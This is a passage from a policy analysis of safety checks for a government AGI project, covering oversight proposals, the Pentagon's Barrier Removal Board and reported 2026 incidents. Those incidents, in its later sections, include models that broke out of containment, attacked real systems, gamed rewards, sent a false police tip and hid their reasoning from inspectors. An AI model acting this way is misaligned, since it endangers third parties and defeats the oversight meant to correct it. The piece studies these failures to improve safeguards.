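- Data centers would go in remote places, partly because town records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal secrets.

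The last item recalls Hanford, where secrecy left the neighbors with nobody to ask questions for them. But Harris and Harris would also add a good deal of oversight:

- Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to approve major decisions.
- An "ombudsman" with deep technical expertise would work full time on the danger of losing control, and would have some authority over the whole project.
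- Overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
- The government would pay for security, control and oversight, because investors have little reason to.
- The project would be able to halt if it found a serious security breach, if control looked too difficult, or if oversight was close to failing.

Harris and Harris concede that "checks and balances take time to develop and they slow down progress", but they want them in place from the beginning because a small group in control of a superintelligence might be able to defeat any check added later. Their argument about timing is sound. NASA gave its safety engineers more independence only after losing two crews, and a program whose worst accident is irreversible could not wait for that accident before making such a change.

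The design has a weakness similar to one at NASA, because the ombudsman would report to the project's leaders, who would be under pressure to move fast. Direct access could help a warning reach them, but they could still overrule it. Joint approval of major decisions would be a stronger check if each leader could block a decision, as each of the Navy's three submarine offices can. Harris and Harris don't specify how many people must approve or which decisions count as major.

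They also give a reason to want more than one reviewer. The researchers they asked, 12 current or former employees of leading AI companies, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent. If 10 designs in 100 were dangerous, instead of 1 as in the earlier example, a second review would be worthwhile once an accident was about 5 times as harmful as a needless hold, instead of 56 times. The researchers were guessing about a finished system, not about each decision in building it, but anyone who believes even their low figure should be willing to accept many false alarms.

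### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

Officials have already begun to streamline the military's use of AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The memo is about adopting AI rather than building AGI, but it shows which checks officials regard as obstacles when they want to move quickly.

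Hegseth ordered the undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". It can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and it can send other obstacles up the chain for immediate resolution. Hegseth named these areas as sources of "blockers":

- data sharing;
- authorizations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network;
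- test and evaluation, and certification;
- contracting;
- hiring and the management of talent;
- any other policy that inhibits rapid experimentation and fielding.

This list combines very different kinds of friction. Slow hiring and contracting rarely protect against faulty machines, whereas testing and certification are meant to do so. Cuts to such checks preceded the Titan IV and Mars failures of the 1990s. The board can waive either kind by the same procedure.

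Other parts of the memo add similar pressure. The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, as a "primary procurement criterion". Officials who refuse a data request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also asked for measurements of speed, use and effect on missions, but not for a count of accidents or near misses. Leaders who see monthly figures on delay but none on harm will notice wrongful holds much more easily than wrongful approvals.

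The memo's central premise is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system reliably does what people intend. Hegseth offered no estimate of either risk. The premise cannot be right for every use of AI by three million people. It may well be true of a chatbot that drafts travel memos, whose mistakes do little harm, but it is much less likely to be true of software that recommends targets.

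### The case for the board

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous in a military race. In a speech at SpaceX, he called the barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

The best evidence for this view comes from *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer. Authorizations to operate routinely take three to six months or longer, while Hegseth allows 30 days. During such a long review, a company may release a better model that corrects known flaws, so the delay can leave soldiers with the less safe version.

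Some of the work is also duplicated. Suppose the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would start again, with no obligation to read the Air Force's evidence. They should test how the system copes with turbines, but they gain little by repeating every check of the same software.

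The board's power also has limits. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing laws and regulations on surveillance, security and democratic processes, though it would not let its suppliers set the rules.

Courtney doubts that the board is the right remedy even for delay, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear. He proposes a standing path to certification, with different levels of assurance. That path would be safer as well as faster if officials set the tests for each level before they faced a particular deadline.

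### The case against it

Critics in procurement law object that Hegseth treats oversight and speed as opposites, which makes a basic requirement negotiable. They also object to a contract clause he ordered that lets the military put a company's AI to "any lawful use". The clause leaves the government to manage risks that the supplier might otherwise have limited, while the Pentagon is losing the contracting staff who would have to manage them. A reasonable argument for the clause is that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But removing the company's limits makes the government's own checks more important.

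The board also lacks independence, because Michael is responsible for accelerating AI and his board decides which rules to waive. The Pentagon's AI office, which once reported to the deputy secretary, now reports to him too. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the change had helped the office "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In the Navy's submarine program, by contrast, a manager with a schedule to meet cannot waive a technical requirement.

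Homeland Security went further in October 2026 by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Congress provides a partial safeguard. The defense act it passed in December 2025 requires a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days. It also requires the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards for assessing AI models, including how to test them. The board cannot waive these duties, but it could probably waive an individual test, because the detailed procedures would be the Pentagon's own policy.

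Cutting staff can also weaken an office that is protected by law. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 civilian positions to 30, to save a projected $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon lost much of its ability to test without any board waiving a testing rule. Staffing has since partly recovered.

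### What has happened since January

The board's individual waivers do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many waived safety tests and how many waived paperwork. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed. The Pentagon has brought in many more AI suppliers, but it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects and has not explained their status. The rules may no longer be the main obstacle. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon now lacks the staff, policies and equipment to evaluate what it adopts, and that operators will stop using systems they have learned not to trust.

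On June 5 Trump signed a national security memorandum that repeated the 30-day target. One of its four pillars was assurance, the work of making sure AI is reliable and controllable, but it assigned no office or money to that work. An existing office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

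The Army is trying to make a check faster rather than waive it. Project Gatekeeper, which began on October 23, speeds up the accreditation of companies' software, and the Army plans to have leading AI models help with the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). This could preserve most of the protection with much less delay, but the AI that tests a program might overlook the same flaws as the AI that wrote it.

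Less than a year of experience says little about safety either way, because the harm from the Pentagon's earlier cuts took years to appear.

### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from the opposite concern. The paper takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks what would make such a project safer. It proposes seven features:

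1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Staff who disagree with a decision can take their case to a panel through a representative, without giving their names.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
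3. **A board.** Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows rival countries' progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of a model.
6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
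7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have when they help to develop better AI.

The project would have to present a safety case to the board before training a model, after its initial training, before staff use it internally, and before it gets access to more data, systems or computing power. A supermajority would have to approve each step.

A supermajority is a sensible compromise between the voting rules compared earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the board's size, but two of the board's models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, have up to five members. If four of five must approve, and members have the same error rates as before, the board would approve about 0.7 percent of the dangerous designs and hold about 8 percent of the safe ones, compared with 20 and 10 percent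 for a single reviewer.

Independence would be hard to achieve, though. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Suitable members might therefore come from a few safety organizations and share the same assumptions.

The right to pause has good precedents, including the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. Pausing is also relatively safe, because a half-trained model does nothing while the computers are idle. A saboteur could abuse the right, so a pause of more than about an hour would need senior approval. Reporting need not be slow. In 1959 the government set up the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, and within a year it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

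The safety case is the hardest part. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may know how to write a convincing one for a very advanced model by the time the project can train it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Aschenbrenner would worry that a long pause could give China the lead. The geopolitics division and the verification project partly address this worry because they could help both countries pause together, but the technology to verify such an agreement is not ready. If it never is, the project's leaders would have to either pause and risk losing a race they think they must win, or go ahead without a convincing safety case.

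### Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would replace the Manhattan Project model with a public, civilian-led program like Apollo. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The two estimate that the program would cost the equivalent of about $100 billion a year today. It would pay for safety and security research, rigorous testing, public education and useful civilian applications.

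They argue that secrecy would reduce public trust in the program. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet people associated it with bombs and invisible radiation, and its growth slowed sharply.

Openness would reduce the secrecy that did so much harm in the Manhattan Project, but it would not be enough by itself. Apollo was public too, and Congress learned of NASA's severe review of its spacecraft contractor only after the fire. Chessen and Martell don't say who could stop an unsafe system.

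### Control by degrees

Other analysts doubt that the government will ever merge the companies into one project. AI developers belong to, or depend on, some of the most valuable corporations in the world, and seizing them would be extremely difficult, both legally and financially. These analysts expect "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government gradually takes more control as its security worries grow. It might start by requiring reports, then place inspectors inside the companies, and later demand seats on their boards or the right to approve large training runs.

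The new demand for outside auditors and the bill to station evaluators inside companies fit this prediction fairly well. Gradual control adds checks to private work instead of removing them from public work, and it keeps several competing teams. But the checks would accumulate without an overall design, and there might be no one with authority over a danger involving two companies or two agencies. Europe's rocket builders lacked such an authority when their stages did not fit together.

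### Objections to the whole idea

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, say they think any national race to superintelligence would be unacceptably dangerous. They grant that a single project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from terrorists. But they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control as high, and would rather build the means for an international halt. They think the risk of losing control is also high if companies continue much as they do now, so their case against a national project depends heavily on whether a halt is achievable.

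Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison behind many of these plans. Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command suited to a weapon of mass destruction, and Harris and Harris borrow from the nuclear chain of command. But a US president can order a nuclear launch alone, so that system is a poor model for spreading power. Gibbons adds that the heads of AI companies also make momentous decisions alone when they release a model, but that the harm comes later, as users find malicious uses for it.

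A chain of command settles who may give an order, and a two-key system can stop one person from launching a missile alone. Neither would reveal that a model behaves differently once millions of people are using it. Detecting that requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and someone has to be able to withdraw the model.

The proposals compare as follows. Soft nationalization could include any of these checks, so it has no column.

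| Check | US-China Commission | *The Project* | Harris and Harris | Department of War memo | Hastings-Woodhouse | Chessen and Martell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop work on safety grounds | Not addressed | Left to the project's leaders | Adds, inside the project | Not addressed | Adds, through a binding board | Not addressed |
| Safety testing | Not addressed | Rejects slow evaluations | Adds | Board can waive non-statutory rules | Adds safety cases at checkpoints | Adds |
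| Protection for staff who object | Not addressed | Not addressed | Adds | Not addressed | Adds | Not addressed |
| Role of Congress | Keeps, with multiyear contracts | Adds Senate confirmation | Keeps, with less control of yearly budgets | Keeps existing laws | Adds a law creating the board | Not addressed |
| Contracting rules | Loosens | Not addressed | Not addressed | Board can waive non-statutory rules | Not addressed | Not addressed |
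| Secrecy and vetting | Not addressed | Adds a great deal | Adds, with faster background checks | Loosens internal limits on data | Keeps | Reduces secrecy |

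## Do lessons from bombs, rockets and submarines carry over to AGI?

Plans for an AGI project borrow freely from the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the nuclear chain of command, but software that can act on its own differs from a bomb or a submarine in ways that affect safety. Some of these differences make bureaucratic friction more valuable, and others make familiar kinds of friction nearly useless. Direct evidence now also comes from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which published accounts in the second half of 2026 of how their own checks had failed.

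### Nothing to certify against

Inspectors check submarine welds against written requirements, which are based on well-understood facts about steel and seawater and on lessons from the loss of USS *Thresher*. Nobody has equivalent requirements for AGI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

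This makes certifying the model itself much less valuable than certifying a submarine's hull. Congress could require that a model never deceive its operators, and the project could file thousands of pages of documentation, but no existing test can establish that a model meets the requirement. Managers would probably waive it, as NASA waived thousands of the shuttle's requirements, or treat the documentation as proof.

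The equipment around the model is easier to certify, because questions such as whether a training computer can reach the internet have definite answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar check on training environments, the settings in which a model practices its tasks. By the spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, wrote a common specification, and made staff re-certify every repaired environment before using it again. These steps resembled Apollo's configuration control. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

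### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Rocket engineers learned a great deal from explosions. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that an AGI project could learn the same way, because losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. This makes the harm from an accident enormous in the review formula, which justifies many false alarms.

But many steps in AI development are easy to reverse. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Others are much harder to reverse. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can get them back. Friction is most valuable just before steps that are hard to reverse, such as connecting a model to the internet or letting it help build its successor, and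 a project could be much more relaxed about the rest.

### A field that changes in weeks

Slow reviews are less valuable when AI progress is fast. A six-month review of a model that the developer will replace in three months protects hardly anyone, and each week of delay holds back more progress. Just hurrying the reviewers is a poor solution, judging by the drug approvals that regulators rushed through before deadlines.

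One remedy is to tie reviews to progress instead of the calendar. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations each time effective computing power doubled. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If effective computing power grew 1,024-fold, OpenAI's rule would require ten evaluations, Anthropic's five and Google DeepMind's three, however quickly the growth came. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the threshold for reporting a dangerous ability well below the threshold for pausing, so that leaders hear about it while they still have time to decide.

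Automatic limits are most useful when speed matters, because they take almost no time to apply. A person who has to read the evidence and call a meeting may be too slow even if the alarm works perfectly.

### Dangerous before anyone releases it

A launch review can protect people from a rocket because most of the danger begins at launch, but an AI model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it could get out of their control before they finish training it.

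Something like the last of these happened in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's safety policy, reports that OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. A review held only before release would therefore not have covered it.

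Much of the existing friction still comes at release. Under OpenAI's framework for complying with California and European Union rules, risk assessments apply to released models but only in some cases to models the company uses internally. Earlier checks would be more valuable. The closest historical match is the rules that Los Alamos wrote for critical experiments after Louis Slotin's death, which addressed the danger during laboratory work, before a weapon was finished.

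OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, does move them earlier. It divides a model's life into three stages:

1. Researchers train and test the model in isolation, with no live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's own behavior to prevent harm.
2. Employees use it for real work. At this stage it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.
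3. The public gets access.

A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to a wider group of users, which is a sensible place for friction. But an internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so nobody outside the organization can stop a move the way the Navy's engineers can stop a submarine's program manager.

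### Harm by the people in charge

This comparison doesn't count the deliberate use of a weapon as an accident, so the historical record here offers little evidence about whether AGI's owners might use it to take power, a danger that worries many people. OpenAI itself has written that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to prepare a response to "internal power grabs".

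Safety engineers inside the project could do little about this, because the leaders they would have to restrain could transfer or dismiss them. This makes outside oversight more valuable, perhaps more so than in any of the earlier programs. The best precedent is Congress's closure of DARPA's Total Information Awareness program, though some of that work continued in secret elsewhere.

### How checks on AI performed in 2026

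On September 20, an OpenAI agent doing an information-search task in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but nobody stopped the job for two and a half hours.

OpenAI had published a rule for such cases a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If the rule applied here, as seems likely, they took about five times as long as it allowed. The delay did no known harm, but it could matter more with a larger job. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. In two and a half hours, that many agents would do 25,000 hours of work,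 about as many hours as one person works in 12 years.

The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and it added two independent barriers. It also built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers didn't include an off switch in their own programs. If the central control fails, the models stop. This is good engineering, similar in kind to Hanford's shutdown rods, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

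Anthropic's failures that summer came from a fault that its own monitoring was poorly suited to detect. It had hired an outside partner to test its models' hacking ability. The partner's system told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open. The models attacked real computer systems. All four incidents that Anthropic eventually found arose in tests built by that partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

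The open connection was only part of the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers later altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, although in some of the original incidents the models had tried to stop.

Anthropic found these cases partly because it kept records and partly because a competitor's disclosure, OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident, prompted a search. The search would probably not have happened if OpenAI had kept the incident secret. Nobody had planned for one company's report to serve as a safety check on another, so this is a modest, modern example of friction working as a hidden safety mechanism.

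Detection was slower in a less serious set of cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have, or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic judged the real-world effects of all these cases minimal, but a two-month delay would also be too long if a model did something more harmful.

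Anthropic found that human reviewers had also contributed to the problems by sometimes dismissing correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. This happens when most alarms are false, so staff in a program with many needless holds are likely to stop believing the alarms.

The best evidence that a check on AI is useful comes from an experiment that removed one, the vetting of training environments. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The experiment exaggerates the benefit of ordinary vetting, because the flawed environments that reviewers miss would make up a small part of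 a normal training run. It is still more direct evidence than almost anything in the history of rockets, where removing a check to measure its effect would have been unethical because people could have died.

Release reviews have also delayed a model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and the company wanted to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized actions. It is unknown whether the delay prevented any harm.

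### Looking from outside

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

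A submarine with bad welds is fairly safe in shallow water. METR's review came close to saying that Anthropic's models were fairly safe in a similar way, because they were not yet very capable. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. The review is also a good argument for outside oversight with access to confidential material, since the public report alone would have reassured readers more than it should have.

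Advanced AI models are becoming harder to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Hardware inspectors don't face these problems, because a weld doesn't change when someone inspects it and steel hasn't become harder to X-ray over time.

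### When the reviewers can see less

Review could let through many more dangerous designs if models become harder to inspect. Suppose three independent reviewers must all approve a design, and each misses 20 percent of dangerous ones. Together they let through 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of the dangerous designs. If harder inspection raises each reviewer's miss rate to 50 percent, they let through 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

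Now suppose that the reviewers also rely on the developer's own tests, which fail to show 30 percent of dangerous faults to anyone. For each reviewer to miss 50 percent overall, each must miss two-sevenths of the remaining faults (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5). With n reviewers, the share of dangerous models that get through is

0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)ⁿ.

The results for several arrangements are:

| Arrangement (all must approve) | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held |
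|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers, each missing 20% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three independent reviewers, each missing 50% | 12.5% | 27% |
| Seven independent reviewers, each missing 50% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Three who all rely on the developer's tests | 31.6% | 27% |
| Seven who all rely on the developer's tests | 30.0% | 52% |
| Two who rely on the developer's tests and one who runs separate tests | 17.9% | 27% |

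If the reviewers are independent, a project can make up for poor visibility by adding more of them, but it would then hold back half of its safe models. If they all rely on the developer's tests, adding four reviewers nearly doubles the false alarms and catches almost no additional faults. Replacing one of the original three reviewers with someone who runs separate tests cuts dangerous approvals by more than 40 percent without adding false alarms, even though that person also misses half of the faults.

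The numbers are invented, and the real miss rates could be higher or lower. A very capable model might behave well in every test anyone thought to run, and then even separate testers would miss the same problems. But the ranking of the arrangements doesn't depend much on the exact figures. An AGI project would benefit more from one well-equipped outside tester than from several more officials reading the developer's report.

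### The rival who skips the checks

The best argument for speed is that checks, though they work, only protect people from the project that uses them. A rival with fewer checks may get to AGI first. If the rival's system causes a disaster, the careful project's reviews will not have prevented it, and the time they took may have let the rival win.

Checks that make a project's AGI safer could still raise the total risk of catastrophe if the delay lets a more dangerous rival win. Suppose that a project without checks would beat its rival 80 percent of the time, and that its AGI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 20 percent for the rival's. The total risk would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12 percent. If checks halved the project's own risk to 5 percent but let the rival win 40 percent of the time, the total would fall only slightly, to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or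 11 percent. If the rival won more than about 47 percent of the time, the total risk would be higher than without checks.

The argument is therefore sound in principle, and it should worry anyone who wants an AGI project to have years of hearings. It is much weaker against the checks that companies have used. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause lasted 11 days, although some work stayed on hold for longer. An 11-day pause can't raise a rival's chance of winning from 20 percent to 47 percent unless the two are within days of each other.

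Checks also require continuing resources. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That would be a real handicap in a close race, but the proportion is about the same as the 18 percent added cost that consultants attributed to Pentagon regulation in 1994, much of which went on paperwork with less connection to safety.

Some friction, such as security work, slows a project's rival instead. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A few weeks spent on security may be the fastest way to stay ahead, because a project whose weights are stolen by a spy loses its lead, and the stolen copy has no checks at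 all.

The calculation above fixes the rival's risk at 20 percent, but a race can also make the rival more reckless. Barnett and Scher expect a US national project to set off an arms race, and other countries might try to sabotage the project. The rival may also have mostly given up, as Germany had by 1942. But the Soviet Union really was competing with the US submarine fleet, and it lost several submarines because it accepted greater risks to catch up. Intelligence about how close and how careful a rival is could be more valuable than finishing another month sooner.

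Another reply is to get the rivals to slow down together. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

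This would remove much of the argument for skipping checks, because a company would lose less by waiting if its competitors had to wait too. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. SUBSAFE has force because an uncertified submarine stays in port, and the proposal has no equivalent yet.

On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic had already called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to help by changing companies' incentives and making companies easier to monitor. These statements are some evidence that the companies would accept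 limits, since companies determined to race don't usually ask for them. However, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that rivals might have trouble agreeing even on a voluntary pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work but neither was stopping.

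An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the means to halt its development internationally, because this would also help against terrorism and instability. If countries can verify an international halt, there is little case for cutting safety checks to win a race. If they can't, the argument for cutting them is still serious in the final months of a close race, but it is a poor reason to omit them from the start.

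### Keep, redesign or drop

A government AGI project could sort its friction as follows. The last column shows how well the history supports each verdict for AGI, given the differences above.

| Friction | Verdict | Main historical evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals by managers who read the same summaries | Drop most | Four levels of review approved *Challenger* | Firm |
| Tests by people who gather their own evidence | Keep | Titan IV, the Mars failures, the false steel tests at Bradken | Firm |
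| Independent technical authority | Keep, or create | Navy submarines; the overruled engineers before *Challenger* | Fairly firm |
| Configuration control for training and containment | Keep, but automate | Early Atlas missiles, Apollo 1 | Moderate |
| Safety cases for the model itself | Redesign | SUBSAFE had known physics to certify against; the shuttle had thousands of waivers | Tentative |
| Records | Keep, but automate | *Thresher*'s missing repair records | Fairly firm |
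| Procurement rules | Drop most | Falcon 9, the early "faster, better, cheaper" missions | Fairly firm for accidents only |
| Outside oversight | Redesign | Hanford's iodine, Trinity's fallout, Total Information Awareness | Fairly firm for public harm, weak for abuse of power |
| Secrecy rules | Redesign | Uranium storage at Oak Ridge, the Philadelphia explosion | Firm that blanket secrecy adds danger |

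Procurement is the easiest place to save time. The project could buy chips, electricity and data centers through quick negotiated contracts, as the US-China Commission suggested, without much effect on the chance of an accident. Bidding rules guard against corruption and high prices, so some may be worth keeping. The contracts should still give the government the right to see test data and run its own tests. The project would also need staff to use those rights, which NASA neglected on Starliner.

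A project could let a body like the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waive requirements for hiring, contracts and office approvals, while only an independent technical authority could waive a test or a containment rule. The authority's engineers would have to answer quickly. They could agree on limits before training began and have software enforce them within seconds. The Navy's system is slower, but it has the advantage of applying to submarines that stay the same for years.

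Safety cases need the most redesign. Until somebody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, the project could require narrower cases about things it can check, such as whether the containment holds, whether the monitors catch planted violations, and how long staff take to stop a job. An auditor could test OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, by setting off a false alarm on a Sunday night. A supermajority of the board could still insist on a fuller argument before the project took an irreversible step. Nobody has tried this on a system as capable as AGI, so the verdict is tentative.

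Automated records would be easy to keep, because AI systems already produce transcripts of almost everything they do. Reading them is harder. Automated readers can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they may share flaws with the models they monitor, so people should re-examine a random sample, as would have suited Bradken's steel.

Secrecy is the most difficult trade-off because it reduces one of the two dangers while increasing the other. The project would have strong reasons to hide its weights and detailed methods from foreign governments, but much weaker reasons to hide accidents, near misses and safety test results from other developers. If the project made a containment mistake and classified it, a second laboratory could repeat it, which would be the modern equivalent of Oak Ridge's uranium storage problem.

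Outside inspectors with security clearances could see what the public can't, as METR did with Anthropic's withheld examples. They would have to report to Congress or a regulator as well as to the project's leaders, and they would need the power to publish a warning if anyone was at risk. Hanford's neighbors had no such inspectors for four decades. It is much harder to know whether inspectors could restrain a president or a small group that already controlled an AGI, and none of the programs compared here tested that.
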